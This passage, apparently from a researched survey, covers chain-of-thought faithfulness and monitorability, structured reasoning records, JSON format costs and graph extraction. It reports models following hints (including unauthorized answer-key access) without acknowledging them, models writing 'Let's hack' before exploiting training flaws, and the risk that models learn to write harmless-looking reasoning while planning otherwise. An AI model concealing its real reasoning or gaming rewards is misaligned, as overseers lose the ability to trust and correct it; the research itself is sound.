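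Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add a technical reason. In a single pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so it can carry a result from the end of one pass to the start of the next. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

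Easier questions don't need written reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared answers with and without a chain of thought for 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Those models are old, but the result points to a lasting problem. If a model can answer just as well without the text, the text need not describe how it got the answer.

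### What chains of thought leave out

Suppose a model answers that Advil isn't safe with warfarin. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes it is safe. The model now answers "safe" and explains that the dose is low. Even if the dose is low, that explanation fails the faithfulness check because it doesn't mention the professor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts where the answers' positions formed a pattern, or where an authority figure favoured one answer. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause.

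In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. As Young reports their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. (*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead describes 25% as the low figure for some kinds of hint.)

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The average was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful. The kind of hint made a big difference:

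| What the hint said about the suggested answer | Answers influenced | Hint acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

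(The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options.)

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so it doesn't show that models have become more faithful. A second scoring method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, raised the figure for the professor from 53.9% to 97.3%. The figure probably rose because a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that he changed its answer.

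Some unacknowledged cases may also be due to chance. The 650 answers that matched a supposed earlier choice came from 5,976 runs. If 6% of answers would have changed anyway, and a third of those happened to match the hint, that would account for about 120 of the 650.

Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answers did so in only 28.6%, so someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the mentions. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning.

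### Monitoring reasoning that may be incomplete

Korbak and 40 co-authors, many of them at leading AI companies, argue that a chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. An automated monitor could read it and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, and developers could block or investigate the action. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Harmful plans that need working memory should leave some trace in the text. Simpler plans may leave one too, because models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to.

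The group calls this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards right answers, however the model reaches them, could make the text drift away from readable English. New architectures could do long reasoning inside the network without writing it out. Rewarding text that looks safe could teach a model to write harmless text while it plans something else. Even now, a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence that a model is safe. The group recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

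OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes measuring monitorability efficiently as an open problem and offers substitutes that are easier to measure, such as how legible the text is.

Developers can also train the text directly. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, rewarded models for writing steps that the necessary evidence supports. If the model does well on a question, its unsupported steps earn only part of the credit. If it does badly, its supported steps take only part of the blame. The final answer earns

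- +y if it is right,
- 0 if the model wrongly declines to answer,
- −x if it is wrong,

where x and y are the shares of right and wrong answers before training. A model that started with 60% right and 30% wrong would gain 0.3 for a right answer and lose 0.6 for a wrong one. Guessing would then pay only if the model was more than two-thirds sure.

On three sets of multi-step questions, this method lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.7 points and raised the rate of right ones by 1.6 points compared with earlier training methods. However, the paper uses "faithful" to mean that sources support the reasoning steps. The training makes the text easier to check against sources, but a model could learn to write supported steps without using them to reach its answers. Korbak and colleagues see this danger in rewarding the text itself.

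### Does a structured record solve the problem?

Structured records seem to offer a way out:

1. A program computes the answer from the record.
2. Nothing outside the record can therefore affect the answer.
3. So the record shows what produced the answer.

This works when a solver, a database query or an inference engine does the computing. The professor's opinion then can't change the verdict on Advil unless it is one of the premises. Young makes a similar point about Faithful Chain-of-Thought, one of the 2023 systems described earlier, but adds that the point doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols.

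The argument fails when a language model reads the record and then answers in free text. A prompt could contain F1 to F3 along with the professor's opinion, and the model could cite the three facts but base its answer on the opinion. A user could easily look up the cited facts, but they wouldn't show that the opinion had influenced the answer.

Even when a program computes the answer, the argument covers only the steps after the record is written. A language model has often chosen the facts, translated the rules or drawn the causal graph before then, and a hint can influence that work. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to mistranslate the "unless" in R3. The record would accurately show how the solver reached its verdict, but not why the model mistranslated the rule.

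This is still an improvement, because the hint can now affect the answer only through a wrong or missing formula. Someone with the drug label can spot a wrong formula without knowing why the model wrote it. A missing formula, such as an exception for patients with ulcers, is harder to notice.

Whether it matters that a structured record doesn't explain how the model found its derivation depends on what the checker wants to know. A doctor who asks about Advil and warfarin only needs the derivation to be sound and its premises well sourced. A developer who wants to know whether the model would deliberately mislead a patient learns little from that derivation, because a log of drug facts doesn't record the model's intentions. A chain of thought sometimes reveals an intention to mislead.

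### Accuracy under strict formats

A language model has to write a structured record in a fixed format, often JSON, which labels each piece of content with a field name. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such formats could greatly reduce accuracy. The table gives percentages for school mathematics problems.

| Model | Right, ordinary text | Right, JSON with set fields | JSON that a program couldn't read |
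|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that unreadable output was not the main cause. That is clearly right for GPT-3.5. For Claude and Llama, though, the share of unreadable answers is nearly as large as the drop in accuracy, so broken formatting may explain much of it. (The team had another model extract the answers, which should have rescued some of them.)

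When GPT-3.5 was asked to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, it always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Structured formats often improved classification, where they limit the possible answers. For example, Gemini became much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses.

Later researchers tried to find out where the loss comes from. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, mention a 2024 reply by dottxt that blamed unfair comparisons, and they give a proof that partly supports it. Constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens, is the method behind graph-constrained reasoning. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the constraint allows the right answer, then

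P(right answer with constraint) = P(right answer without it) / Z.

Z is the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each position in the right answer. Z can't exceed 1, so the constraint can't make the right answer less likely. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.45, "safe" 0.30 and forbidden tokens 0.25. Then Z is 0.75, and dividing by Z raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.60 and that of "safe" to 0.40.

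The proof applies only to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues say that constraining the reasoning itself generally has unpredictable effects. When they constrained only the final answer in the last-letter task, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points for all six models in the comparison. Part of that gain came from giving the program a description of a valid answer, which provides more information than a format alone.

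*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking a model for a format from that of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, asking lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, while the effect of enforcing it was 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. The two results may be compatible, because Fan's format had fields for the known values, the approach and every step with its verification, and the model often ran out of space. When Fan asked for the same content in prose, accuracy was 80.7%.

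Fan argues that a format does harm when a problem already takes most of a model's capacity. That fits many of the results, but nobody can easily tell beforehand how much capacity a model has to spare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same as Haiku without the format (89.3%), yet lost less than a point with it. Fan also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but that is only 7 answers out of 133.

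All these groups tested letting the model reason freely before it fills in the format. Lee and colleagues found that this recovers most of the loss, and Fan measured a recovery of about 80% for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The drawback for a checker is that the model writes the record after it has reached its answer. To pass the faithfulness check, the system would need a program that recomputes the answer from the record and uses that result. If the two answers differ, the user also gets a warning that something is wrong.

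### Tokens, upkeep and lost nuance

According to *To CoT or not to CoT?*, much of the benefit of chain of thought comes from carrying out symbolic steps, which a symbolic solver does better. So free-text reasoning improves accuracy most on problems where a program could improve it even more. On other questions, the main reason to use structure is to make the answer easier to check.

Structured output can take fewer tokens than free text. On Fan's mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini used 752 tokens for an ordinary chain of thought and 852 for the demanding format, but 436 when it could choose its own JSON fields and 328 when it had to submit its answer through a function call. Accuracy also fell, from 60% with the ordinary chain of thought to 51% with its own JSON fields and 10% with the function call, because the model left out its reasoning.

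Structured records can take far more work to maintain than free text, which has no store to update. When a drug label changes, for example, somebody must update the drug database and then check the rules that use the changed entry. A hospital might find this worthwhile for drug interactions that its doctors look up every day, but a knowledge base would not be worth building for a single question.

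More detailed rules also take more work to maintain. A separate bleeding rule for each of 20 NSAIDs would capture the differences in risk that R1 ignores, but people would then have to review 20 rules instead of one.

### Will general learning make structure unnecessary?

Systems that learn from large amounts of data have often overtaken hand-built ones. If this continues, an ontology that takes years to write may be obsolete before it is finished, because the next general model will do better without it. ARIA's change of course and Cyc's limited breadth, both described earlier, give this view some support. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that even the difficulty with formats is disappearing in newer models.

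This is a good argument against building structure to make answers more accurate, but a weaker one against building it for auditing. A model that is right 99% of the time still doesn't show which answers are wrong. An applicant refused a benefit needs a reason they can contest. A hospital that finds a wrong drug entry wants to correct it once and know that every later answer will use the correction.

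However, auditing has to make up for any loss of accuracy. Suppose a free-text system is wrong 5% of the time and a structured one 10%. If nobody checks the free text, the structured system lets fewer errors through only if its checkers catch more than half of its errors. The experiments with readers in the previous section are a reason to measure how many errors checkers catch rather than assume it.

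General learning also makes structured records easier to produce. Language models can now draft entries, formulas and proofs, and a small program can still check each proof. So progress in general models weakens the case for writing knowledge by hand much more than it weakens the case for requiring output that a program can check.

### Extracting a graph from free text

Another option is to let the model write freely and turn the text into a graph afterwards. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) does this without calling a large language model. Its program starts a new step at words such as "So" or "Wait". A small model compares each step with earlier ones and links two steps if one implies or contradicts the other. A neural network then uses the whole graph to predict whether the final answer is right.

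The researchers trained and tested the system on 8,000 chains of thought, half of which ended in a wrong answer. They report an accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, a method that builds a tree by calling a large model. But LCoT2Tree's scores on the four question sets average 75.6%, so the real lead may be only one percentage point. The new system did better on code and science but worse on mathematics, where it scored about 70% and LCoT2Tree scored 79%.

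The graph itself contributed little. When Jaulmes and Alam removed the wording of the steps and kept only their positions and links, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, close to guessing. The system also gives one verdict for the whole chain, so a reader doesn't learn which step is wrong. Because it was trained on final answers, it treats faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer as correct.

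*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) uses graphs extracted from written explanations to compare models' reasoning with experts'. Three models judged each of 84 false health claims that cite real studies, and explained their verdicts. GPT-5 then copied passages from each explanation, and from an expert's review, into a graph leading from the claim through the study's findings to the error in reasoning. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert and the model both identified a hasty generalization, but the model also identified a second error. The graphs make such differences easy to see even when both explanations reach the same verdict.

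| Model | Called the claim incorrect, full study supplied (%) | Called it incorrect, no study (%) | Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4 | 82.1 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6 | 76.6 | 8.3 |

Claude's low match with the expert is partly due to its verdicts, since it called fewer than half of the claims incorrect when it had the study. Reasoning that differed from the expert's wasn't necessarily bad. Between 80% and 87% of each model's separate arguments either matched the expert's or passed two tests, which checked that the study supported the argument and that the argument justified the verdict. But these figures relied on the judgment of one author, who knew which model had written each argument. After this author rechecked the arguments that an automatic test had rejected, the share of Qwen's arguments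 counted as supported by the study rose from about 50% to 81%.

All three models gave the expected verdict more often without the study. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected all of them would have scored 100%, and the models may also have recalled published reviews of these claims. A graph leading from the study to the verdict could therefore show reasoning that the model never used. Extracting a graph from the model's explanation can't fix this, because anything missing from the explanation will also be missing from the graph.

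### The approaches side by side

In the table, "from the query onwards" and similar phrases mean that the record accurately shows how the program reached the answer, but not why the language model wrote that query, formula or graph.

| Approach | Source check | Step check | Consistency check | Faithfulness check | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text chain of thought | Search for each claim | Needs a person or model | Needs a person or model | Often fails | Anything language can express | Reading and judging the text |
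| Hand-built rules with an inference engine | Depends on recorded provenance | A program can do it | A program can do it if entries include negatives or constraints | Passes | Only what people have entered | Writing and upkeep |
| Model reads graph paths, then answers | Look up each triple | Path may not support the answer | Plain triples can't conflict | Not guaranteed | Facts in the graph, plus the model's memory | Building the graph, extra model calls |
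| Program runs a model's query on a graph | Look up each triple | A program can do it | Plain triples can't conflict | Passes from the query onwards | Facts in the graph | Building the graph, checking the query |
| Model trained to look facts up | Easy for retrieved facts only | Reasoning stays in free text | Nothing built in | Shows lookups, not how the model used them | Database, plus what remains in the weights | Special training |
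| Model's formulas with a solver | Compare formulas with the original text | A program can do it | A program can do it | Passes from the formulas onwards | What the logic can express | Checking translations |
| Model's beliefs repaired by a solver | Usually no source except the model | A program can apply the rules, which may be wrong | A program can do it | Passes if the repaired beliefs determine the answer | Statements the model has judged | Many model calls, true beliefs lost |
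| Causal graph with a program | Each arrow needs evidence | A program can do it | Data can test some missing arrows | Passes from the graph onwards | Variables in the graph | Experts or experiments |
| Graph extracted from free text | Search for each claim, compare graph with text | Steps are easier to find but still need judging | A model can flag conflicts | No better than the text | What the extraction keeps | Extra processing, extraction errors |
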